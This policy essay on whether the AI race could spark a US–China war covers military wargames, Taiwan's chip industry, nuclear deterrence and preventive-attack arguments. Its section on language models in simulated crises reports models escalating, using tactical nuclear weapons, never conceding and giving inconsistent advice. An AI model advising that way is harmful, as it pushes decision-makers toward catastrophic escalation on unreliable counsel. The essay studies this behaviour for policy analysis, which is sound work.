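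All the groups allowed the system only if a person gave the final order to fire. A few days later it malfunctioned anyway and fired on a US vessel, killing Americans. The US began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence suggested that the US was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there. Keating's group believed it was on the brink of all-out war.

The malfunction was part of the game's scenario, so the game cannot show how likely one is. It may show how people would behave before and after one, but a larger version that Hoover and Stanford researchers ran earlier is better evidence of that. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 107 national security experts played in 21 teams as advisers to the American president. The teams first set the rules for a new AI weapon on American ships near Taiwan. After learning that the weapon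 had killed members of China's maritime militia, they had to plan a response.

The researchers varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. Neither had a statistically clear effect on the teams' choices, though there was a hint that accuracy mattered. China's reaction did affect their choices. With only 21 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it is not reassuring that experts may choose similar rules for reliable and unreliable weapons.

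### Language models in simulated crises

Lamparth and colleagues also had two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulate the teams. The models and the humans behaved similarly on about half of the 21 possible actions. But in the first round, the models were more likely than the humans to escalate, and GPT-3.5 was more likely to let the AI weapon fire on its own. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another. Describing them as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

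In a better-known experiment from the same period, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of invented countries. As Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, every model escalated early, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

Newer models were no less aggressive in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which matched GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model led a fictional nuclear power. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available.

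GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with a deadline.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally a rule replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of this rule. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 was about to lose and chose nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, but the rule turned them into an all-out attack. This is a simulated example of inadvertent escalation, although Payne decided how often accidents would happen.

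In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) offer a different explanation for these results. The two researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. At first the models kept finding ways out of the crisis, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. They turned to nuclear attacks only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game matter more than any tendency of the models toward violence. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their models could write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list.

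The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

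The gap between 2% and 95% arises partly because Payne counted whole games. A typical game had about 30 decisions, since both sides moved on every turn, and a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to it in nearly half of such games. The rest probably comes from the studies' designs, since Payne's players had to win or lose, while Jensen's models answered one question at a time.

For a government that wants to use these models as advisers, their inconsistency may be a bigger problem than their aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in a different order. On the crisis questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some tries and something milder on others. A president who saw only one answer would not know that another try might have produced very different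 advice.

None of this shows how likely a real government is to start a war. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that pitting models against each other offers limited insight into real escalation. League and Dawson think human games push players to act when real leaders might wait, and no one can check the results against a real nuclear war.

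The model experiments are more useful as tests of tools that armed forces are already adopting. The general who commands US forces in South Korea has said he regularly consults ChatGPT for help with command decisions. If such tools tend to suggest threats, or change their advice from one try to the next, it is better to learn this before a crisis.

### Promises to keep humans in control

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, have not. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this principle.

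These promises apply only to the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI system in the Hoover game controlled conventional weapons, so it would not have broken the promises. They also don't keep AI out of the advice and warnings that reach a leader. If software reports an incoming attack, other software ranks the possible responses, and the president has minutes to choose, the president is formally in control but may do little more than approve the top-ranked response.

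They are also hard to check. Past arms control relied on things that inspectors could measure. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable test exists for AI. A visitor to a Chinese or American command bunker could see an officer at a console, but not how much the officer relied on the software.

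US rules on AI in nuclear command are also unclear. Jon Wolfsthal, then at the Federation of American Scientists, said he knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how to build AI into nuclear command, Futurism reported. The Pentagon insists that a human will always be in the loop. The public text of Trump's June 2026 memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though he also ordered a classified annex. After an accident, the channels Washington and Beijing have agreed on for military matters and AI might help them explain it to each other, provided someone answered in time.

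### Could AI prevent a mistaken war?

Humans came close to nuclear war in 1962 without AI. A system that tracked every ship and submarine accurately might have prevented some of both governments' worst guesses. The Pentagon took up AI partly out of frustration with slow human analysis, because American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had died from threats that were visible in data no one had processed in time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* objects that warnings about AI and nuclear war usually rest on strong negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty. Leaders who don't know how their systems will behave might become more careful, as the Hoover players did when they insisted on a human in the loop.

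The earlier arithmetic also partly supports this reply. If the system were 99.9% accurate instead of 95%, it would raise only about 10 false alarms for every 100 real ones, and an officer would be right to take an alarm seriously. But this holds only when real attacks are reasonably common. No nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so every warning of one has been false, and developers have no real examples to train a system on. AI is therefore more likely to reduce mistakes in tracking ships and aircraft than in warning of nuclear attack.

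Better AI could also be dangerous. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told Keating that if AI helped the United States win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons at once. *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a 2024 RAND Europe study by Black, Eken and colleagues, found "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects and concluded that much depends on how quickly and effectively states adapt.

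An accident leads to war only if leaders choose to answer it with force. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, which caused a diplomatic crisis but no fighting. China was weaker then and relations were friendlier, so a similar mistake now could have worse consequences. Even so, an error by an AI system in calm times would probably lead to angry protests and an inquiry. The same error is much more dangerous when both fleets are at sea and expecting an attack, so the risk depends heavily on how often the two countries get into such crises.

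## The view that the fight would be over Taiwan and its chips

Many analysts think that if AI helps start a war between the United States and China, the war will begin over Taiwan. The island is a democracy of 23 million people about 160 kilometres off the Chinese coast. Nationalist forces retreated there during the Chinese Civil War, and China's Communist leaders have vowed ever since to take control of it. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but it sells the island weapons and has never ruled out fighting for it. The AI race has added a newer worry, because Taiwan makes most of the best chips.

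### What Taiwan makes

Taiwan produces more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the processors that Nvidia, AMD and other American companies design. The Straits Times reported that no other manufacturer could make advanced chips on the scale these companies need.

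A bare processor is of little use for AI until a factory mounts it next to stacks of fast memory on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries data between them. This step is called advanced packaging, and even processors made in the United States have to go to Taiwan for it.

Other companies then build the packaged chips into servers. Taiwan's Foxconn is Nvidia's largest server maker, according to Telegraph India's *China flexes military presence near Taiwan during major global techology event*. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company planned to spend about $150 billion a year in Taiwan, at least ten times as much as five years earlier. Server assembly is probably the easiest of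 these steps to move abroad, and Foxconn already has factories in Mexico and Texas.

### How long it would take to replace

TSMC announced its first advanced American factory, in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. The plant began volume production in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). A second is due to start in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). TSMC plans to move equipment into a third in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). A factory can then take up to a year to reach full output, and longer for the most advanced chips, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). The third plant is therefore unlikely to produce much before late 2028.

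On 4 December 2026 President Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth phase of TSMC's Arizona campus. The full plan costs $265 billion and includes ten chip factories and two packaging plants. Three or four of the ten factories will probably be working by the end of 2029.

Packaging is further behind. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries will make interposers for TSMC in New York State from the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*. The contract does not cover the delicate work of attaching processors and memory to them. If Taiwan's packaging plants stopped before American ones were ready, Arizona could produce more processors than anyone could package.

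Taiwan's chip industry is also hard to catch up with because it is still expanding. TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new generation of chips and bring it to volume production, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). While it expands in Arizona, it is building 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reported that, under an earlier and smaller plan for Arizona, the company expected the finished site to hold about 30% of its capacity for its most advanced chips, those at 2 nanometres and newer.

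Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the time he leaves office in January 2029. Jacobs is more cautious, writing in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that the country would make only about 10% of the world's chips in 2030, even after current projects raise its capacity by half. TSMC is also building a 3-nanometre plant in Japan, and Samsung and Intel are expanding in the United States, so some chips would still be available if Taiwan's supply were cut off. But for the rest of the decade, American AI companies would have far fewer than they plan to buy.

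### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese believe that this dependence protects them as a "silicon shield". They argue that China will not attack because doing so would wreck its own economy, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it cannot do without the chips. The deputy foreign minister, Francois Chih-chung Wu, said Taiwan would try to keep the most advanced technology at home and remain "indispensable", according to TRT World's *Taiwan plans to keep 'most advanced' chip production on home soil*.

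A confidential 2022 analysis for the American chip industry estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut economic output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting. The shield therefore raises *c*, the attacker's cost of fighting in the earlier calculation of preventive war.

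However, high costs do not always deter an invasion. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although its leaders had good reason to expect heavy sanctions. Sherry Hsiao argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that Beijing wants unification regardless of any economic benefit Taiwan could bring.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that TSMC's investments will give the US a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan and so help draw it into a war with China, a nuclear power. He thinks guarding chip factories is not a good enough reason to fight. If Chinese leaders came to believe that most Americans agreed with him, they would be less deterred from attacking.

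### The case for cutting America off

The opposing argument is that this same dependence gives China a reason to shut the factories down. If American AI companies need Taiwan's factories and Chinese companies are learning to manage without them, a shutdown would hurt the United States more. Katzke and Futerman listed chip factories among the targets China might attack if it feared an American superintelligence project. The most important factories are within easy range of Chinese missiles and would take far longer to replace than a data centre.

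American export controls already limit China's access to TSMC's advanced chips, and Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having theirs made abroad. Hsiao points out that a government hoping to capture Taiwan's factories would be unlikely to make its own companies stop relying on them. This is a good argument against the idea that Xi wants to seize the factories, but it does not rule out an attempt to disable them, because China would lose less from their closure if it no longer bought their best chips.

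Cutting off Taiwan's chips could shrink the American lead in computing power, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose American developers have 100 units of computing power, Chinese developers have 10, and both would double their stock every year. The American lead would stay at ten to one. If a war in Taiwan cut American growth to 10 units a year while China's own factories kept its stock doubling, the lead would fall to 110 to 20 (5.5 to one) after one year and 120 to 40 (three to one) after two.

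Denying the United States new chips would work slowly, because its existing chips would keep running. If the United States were a few months from a decisive advantage, destroying TSMC would probably come too late to stop it, and American leaders might rush to use the chips they had. An attack would make more sense if the Chinese government expected a contest lasting five or ten years. The example also assumes that Chinese factories would keep working normally, but a war could lead to sanctions or even American missile strikes on them.

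The 2022 estimate also weakens the argument, because it put China's total losses above America's. China may have reduced its dependence since then, but it would still give up a great deal of ordinary commerce to slow American AI. Doing so would appeal only to leaders who thought AI was worth more than the rest of the economy, or who had already decided to attack for other reasons.

### What changes as both countries build factories

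As China makes more of its own AI chips, it has less to lose from a halt in Taiwanese production, so it is less deterred from attacking Taiwan or cutting off its rivals' chip supply. American export controls have the same side effect, because China has no reason to spare a factory for the sake of chips its companies cannot buy. Selling China more Taiwanese-made chips would give it more reason to spare the factories, but would also help it catch up in AI.

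New chip plants in the United States make it less useful for China to cut off Taiwan's chip supply, because a war in Taiwan would not stop production in Arizona. But they could also make Washington less willing to fight for the island. That risk gives Taiwan a reason to want to keep the newest technology at home, and it has rejected a proposal from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to split chip production evenly with the United States.

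A Chinese leader who wants the option of cutting off American access to Taiwan's chips can probably wait beyond 2030. In theory, China would do the most damage to American AI by acting before then, while Arizona still can't replace much of Taiwan's output. This is preventive logic again, with chip factories shifting the balance. But American dependence on Taiwan is falling very slowly. TSMC will start volume production of its next-generation A14 chips in 2028, and if Taiwan keeps its newest factories at home, American companies will still want chips from the island in the early 2030s. Meanwhile, China's own chip industry and navy will get stronger.

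### Invasion, blockade, quarantine and small islands

China could use force or pressure against Taiwan in several ways, and their effects on AI differ a great deal.

| Action | What China would do | Likely effect on American AI | Likely effect on Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Land troops and try to take the main island | Most new advanced chips stop, possibly for years | Sanctions, and loss of whatever it still buys from Taiwan |
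| Blockade | Use warships, aircraft and the threat of missiles to close ports and airspace | New chips stop at once if flights stop, or later if only fuel runs out | Similar losses, but easier to reverse |
| Quarantine | Send coast guard and customs officers to inspect or turn back some ships | Delays, or a serious shortage if China singles out chips or factory supplies | Little direct loss unless the United States retaliates |
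| Seizure of an outlying island | Occupy a small island that Taiwan controls | No direct loss, though investors might panic | Probably tighter American controls |

An invasion would probably shut down TSMC's factories even if nobody bombed them. They need steady power, imported chemicals, spare parts and thousands of specialists, many of whom might flee or refuse to work. China might capture the buildings and still be unable to make chips in them. An invasion is also the action most likely to start a US–China war, and Japan could join. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Under Japanese law, such a situation can allow the country to use its armed forces.

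In a blockade, geography favours China, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Closing the ports alone would not stop chip exports immediately, since chips are small and valuable enough to travel by air, but the factories would eventually run short of electricity. A blockade also gives the other side time to bargain, and China could lift it. It could still lead to fighting if the US Navy escorted cargo ships through, because one side would then have to back down or shoot.

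A quarantine is a milder version that China could present as law enforcement. Officers might demand that ships bound for Taiwan clear Chinese customs first, then wave most of them through. Coast guard ships would enforce the quarantine, so without gunfire it would fall short of open conflict as defined here. China could still use it for denial. If Chinese officers let food and fuel pass but held up chipmaking chemicals, they could put pressure on American AI companies, and Washington would have to decide whether to go to war over it.

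Taiwan's outlying islands play no part in the chip supply. Kinmen is only a few kilometres from the Chinese coast, and Pratas is a remote atoll in the South China Sea, where Taiwan's coast guard confronted Chinese vessels in June 2026. By seizing an island like these, China could test how Washington responds at much less risk than by invading Taiwan. The seizure would count as limited force if anyone fired. AI would be an unlikely motive, since the attack would invite tighter chip controls and gain China nothing in the AI race.

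### What Beijing intends

The office that oversees America's intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification (ODNI, 2026). It expected China to prefer unification without force, but to keep preparing to use force in case Xi ordered it. Chinese officials know that an invasion would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

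Many people had expected the new assessment to be more pessimistic. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said Xi had told his armed forces to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan. Liang (2026) says in *U.S. Intelligence* that the new assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of that remark. Burns may well have been right, since a leader can order an army to be ready without planning to use it.

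The assessment warrants some caution. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) noted that the public version did not explain its reasoning and came out while Trump was taking a softer line on China. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, objected that the assessment discusses only an invasion, although the Chinese armed forces have other options. The assessment also does not cover whether China plans to invade in 2028 or 2029, the last two years before 2030. China's plans can change in that time, for example if Taiwan elects a president in January 2028 whom Beijing finds intolerable.

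In May 2026, Xi warned Trump that the two countries could come into conflict if Washington handled Taiwan badly. The language was calmer at their November summit in Shenzhen. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations, and that Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* explains that this is long-standing American policy, and that China wants Washington to go further and oppose independence outright.

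Arms sales to Taiwan may be a better guide to American policy than these phrases. Congress approved a $14 billion package in January, but the White House has held it up and Trump has called it a possible "negotiating chip", according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). The delay could reassure Xi that he can make progress by talking. It could also persuade him that Trump would not fight, and ODNI lists possible American intervention among the factors Beijing will weigh before using force.

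### Whether its forces are ready

Xi has removed so many generals that five of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces, are empty. In September 2026 the party expelled Zhang Youxia, long seen as Xi's closest military ally and the most senior officer with combat experience. A security scholar in Singapore said in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) that the commission's seats may stay vacant until the party congress in late 2027.

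The purges have also reached the units that would lead an attack on Taiwan. Xi has removed commanders in the Eastern Theatre Command, which is responsible for the island. According to Singh, in *How Xi Jinping’s sweeping military purge echoed*, the Rocket Force, whose missiles would probably open a campaign, lost two commanders in little more than two years, and no successor to the second had appeared in public by October 2026. The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) cites a count of more than 100 senior officers removed across the armed forces between 2022 and February 2026.

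The purges probably make an invasion before 2028 less likely. Landing an army across 160 kilometres of sea requires the navy, air force, missile units and ground troops to work together under fire, and China last fought a war in 1979. Ruby Osman, a China analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, told The Straits Times that upheaval on this scale was bound to cause problems for such complex operations, though she thought routine ones were unaffected. A quarantine is much closer to a routine operation. But officers promoted because their predecessors were purged may be slow to tell Xi that a plan will fail.

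Taiwan counted 79 Chinese warplanes near the island during the four days of Computex in June. China sends aircraft or ships almost every day, so such flights are poor evidence of an imminent attack. But they train crews, tire out Taiwan's forces and make real preparations harder to spot.

### How much of the risk comes from AI

China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, when TSMC was a young company and AI had no strategic importance. It did so again in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, two months before the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China. Taiwan's status caused both crises, and a good part of today's risk would remain even if AI progress stopped.

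Hsiao argues that the race has raised Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington. If she is right, AI mainly affects whether the United States would join a war, which could make a US–China war more or less likely. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that China attacks and a 50% chance that the United States then fights, so the chance of war between them is 5%. If AI chips raise the chance of American intervention to 70% and China is still as likely to attack, the risk rises to 7%. But if the prospect of facing American forces also cuts the chance of an attack to 6%, the risk falls to 4.2%.

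The timing and targets of any Chinese use of force would help show whether AI or the old dispute over Taiwan was the cause. Force used after a Taiwanese election or a move towards independence would suggest the old dispute, while force used after a breakthrough in an American laboratory, with no political trigger in Taiwan, would point to AI. China has good reason to spare Taiwan's most valuable factories if it wants to govern the island, so early strikes on TSMC, or a quarantine that stopped chips and little else, would be strong evidence that it aimed to cut off the supply of chips.

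China's efforts to make its own chips are much weaker evidence, because American export controls would explain them even if Beijing were not considering war. So far, Xi's public statements fit the older explanation better. In Shenzhen he described AI as a danger for the two countries to manage together and Taiwan as a threat to their relations. In Xinhua's account, he did not connect the two issues.

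## The view that nuclear weapons and doubt about AI will keep the peace

In any crisis over Taiwan or AI, American and Chinese leaders would know that the other side could destroy some of their largest cities the same day. Many specialists expect this knowledge to keep the AI race from leading to war. They doubt that AI will protect anyone from nuclear retaliation, and they think leaders who are unsure what AI can do will hesitate to risk their countries on it.

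James Fearon, whose theory of war explains why a declining state might attack first, makes the most detailed case for the nuclear part of this view. In a 2025 chapter for Perry World House and RAND, he argues that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, and his argument depends little on when the more advanced systems arrive.

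### What nuclear weapons changed

Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population. Nuclear weapons removed that step. Fearon gives North Korea as an example. Its population is 7% of America's and 2% of China's, its economy is tiny, and before nuclear weapons it would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Today no major power can safely invade it, and America's advantage of thousands of warheads has not stopped it from building more of its own.

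Even if an AI boom doubled American output, the United States would be much richer than China but still unable to conquer it without intolerable losses. Losing the AI race would therefore be bad but probably survivable for a trailing state with nuclear weapons, so it would have less reason to attack before it fell too far behind.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. This makes it very unlikely that one nuclear power will send tanks into another's capital, but it does not rule out war. Fearon includes Taiwan among the disputes that might draw high bids.

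AI could overturn nuclear deterrence by letting one country destroy or disable another's nuclear weapons before they are used, or stop them from reaching their targets.

### A strike that nobody can test

To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to hit submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of sensors, missiles and programs would have to work together the first time. Engineers can watch a complicated system like national air traffic control every day and fix what breaks, but nobody can practise on another country's real arsenal. Fearon therefore cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. It might produce better simulations, but there would be no real attacks to check them against.

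An invented example shows how demanding the task is. Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and on average two survive. For a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker's failure rate could be no higher than about one launcher in 20,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, it would need some 60,000 consecutive realistic tests without a failure.

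Real failures would not be independent, and one trick that fooled the attacker's software might save dozens of launchers at once. But a reckless leader might accept the loss of a city or two, in which case the attack would not have to be perfect. Fearon thinks few leaders would ever face a situation where a first strike seemed worth that loss.

### Decoys, coin tosses and isolated computers

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by using dummies. Suppose a country has 100 real missile trucks and 900 dummies that look the same from above. An attacker that fired 300 warheads, one per target, would destroy about 30 of the real trucks. But if AI could recognise nine out of ten dummies, only 190 targets would remain, and 300 warheads would be enough to hit them all. A lot therefore depends on whether AI improves faster at spotting fakes or at making them.

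Fearon relies here on a 2023 book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks the side hiding its weapons has the advantage. An attacker must combine readings from many sensors into one accurate picture of where the weapons are, a task called sensor fusion. Geist argues that doing this for a whole nuclear arsenal may be impossible for any computer, because too much of the necessary information is missing.

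Randomisation is a cheaper defence. Fearon imagines a general who chooses between lines of attack by tossing a coin in private. Even a superintelligence could not predict the choice, because it would lack the information it needed. A missile crew could pick its next hiding place in the same way. Randomisation does not protect against surveillance, however, because an enemy that can track the truck does not need to predict its destination.

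Fearon recommends guarding against hacking with stricter use of air gaps, which keep computers off outside networks. Commanders could also protect radio orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. If an attacker did cut communications, the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored.

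Malware can reach even isolated computers. The Stuxnet worm infected Iranian control computers that were not connected to the internet, probably because someone carried it in on a removable drive. Such operations have been rare partly because they need scarce experts. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI to ease that shortage, so attempts may become more common. Someone attacking a nuclear arsenal this way would still not know whether the malware had reached every weapon until the other side tried to fire.

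Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge of nuclear weapons. He suspects that if a country could do that, its rivals would have worse problems than losing their deterrent. He also complains that nobody can discuss policy sensibly if the other side may invent a new power for AI whenever it meets an objection. This is a fair complaint about debating tactics, but it does not establish what the limits of superintelligence are.

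### Why a perfect shield is unlikely

Missile defence has the same problem, except that the defender is the one who has to succeed every time. If the system has a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 incoming warheads, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

The attacker can also make interception harder. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit can arrive from an unexpected direction. Cheap decoys multiply the objects the defender has to track.

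Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a nuclear bomb delivered some other way. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields there. A nuclear power that no longer trusted its missiles could hide small bombs inside its rival's territory or send underwater drones into the rival's ports. Fearon doubts that AI would catch every such attempt.

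Hiding nuclear bombs in foreign cities might preserve deterrence, but it would also create new risks of accident, theft or a mistaken belief that an attack had begun.

### Could AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are the hardest parts of an arsenal to destroy because they move and hide. Machine learning could help an enemy search for them. War on the Rocks (2022) described how it might be combined with drones and cloud computing to extend surveillance over long distances and into dangerous areas. In his essay urging the United States to race, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

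In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Goldstein and the legal scholar Salib are not convinced that AI would undermine nuclear deterrence. They accept that AI could greatly improve detection, but software can only analyse signals that reach a sensor, and a submarine's faint noise fades and scatters in seawater. They also note that much of the technology in nuclear weapons is old and simple, and that the weapons are not connected to networks. The systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to hack.

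Missile trucks are probably in more danger than submarines, since radar satellites and drones can watch roads but cannot see far into the ocean. AI will also help forces hide. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), in RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, treat "hiding versus finding" as one of four contests that AI could change. They advise American forces to look for ways to use AI for deception, which suggests they do not expect finders to win easily.

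The danger differs between the two countries. Goldstein and Salib name only the United States and Russia as definitely able to destroy the planet today. China has a much smaller arsenal and fewer missile submarines than the United States, so its deterrent would be easier to threaten. Fearon argues, however, that China needs only enough surviving weapons to destroy some American cities. Few American presidents would start a war knowing that five or ten warheads might get through.

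If oceans did become easier to search, governments could adapt. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could station missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. China could not move its submarines into Lake Qinghai before 2030, but the United States probably could not reliably search the whole Pacific by then either. Such a search would need enormous numbers of sensors and vehicles, which someone would still have to manufacture even if AI designed them quickly.

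### How likely is an attack to stop AGI?

The RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash treat the problem as more political than technological. The revised version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), analyses three scenarios for preventive military action and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

Their framework has four variables, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, quoting the study at length (Clark, 2025). The first is how large, fast and lasting the expected shift in power would be. The second and third are how well an attack would work and how much it would cost. The fourth is whether leaders think that war with the rival, or extreme demands from it once it is stronger, is inevitable.

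An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, that whoever gets it first will keep the advantage, and that the winner means to destroy them. They would also have to think they could prevent this by force without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders who believed all of this might gamble on war.

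A leader could hardly hold all these beliefs at once about the United States or China. The last is the least plausible, because an attack large enough to stop a superpower's AI programme for good would be very hard to keep limited. AI may also spread slowly through armies and economies, as most earlier technologies did. If so, the trailing country will have time to catch up, and the first variable will no longer favour an attack. Governments can change the second variable themselves, for example by spreading AI development over many protected data centres so that an enemy could not stop it by destroying a few.

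Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Their framework suggests this may be because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and what it would lose by sharing that power, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to rely on a forecast. The state with AGI may also have better weapons, which would lead it to expect fewer losses from an attack and a better chance of success.

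Burdette and Demelash's ranking implies that if the United States reached AGI first, the greater danger would be an American attack on China's programme. Most warnings about preventive war instead describe a desperate China attacking American data centres. An American attack would still be on a nuclear power, though, and Fearon's argument suggests that having AGI would not make it safe. The ranking also only compares kinds of attack, so even the likelier kind may be very unlikely.

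### When doubt restrains leaders and when it frightens them

Fearon suggests that AI-enabled hacking might make war a little less likely. If each country suspects that the other has penetrated its military computers, neither can be sure that its own ships and missiles will work as planned. Complex operations, such as an invasion of Taiwan, would then look riskier to the side starting them. He calls this a "mild force for peace" and says it applies only if the two sides are about equally good at hacking.

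China's leaders might also doubt that they need to stop an American project. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that Beijing may be content to let the United States reach AGI first because it expects to put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders may also question whether Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. A government willing to let the United States go first would want to spy on American laboratories and would gain little by bombing them.

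But uncertainty can also make leaders more afraid. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that doubts about AGI could strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or close the danger is. The effect probably depends on what leaders are unsure about. A leader who doubts that his own attack would work has a reason to wait, while one who cannot tell how far his rival has got may imagine the worst.

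### Kreps's case for a quicker, clearer race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps worries about the second kind of doubt. In her chapter for Perry World House and RAND, she argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer this period lasts, the more chances there are for a serious mistake, so a faster race could be safer.

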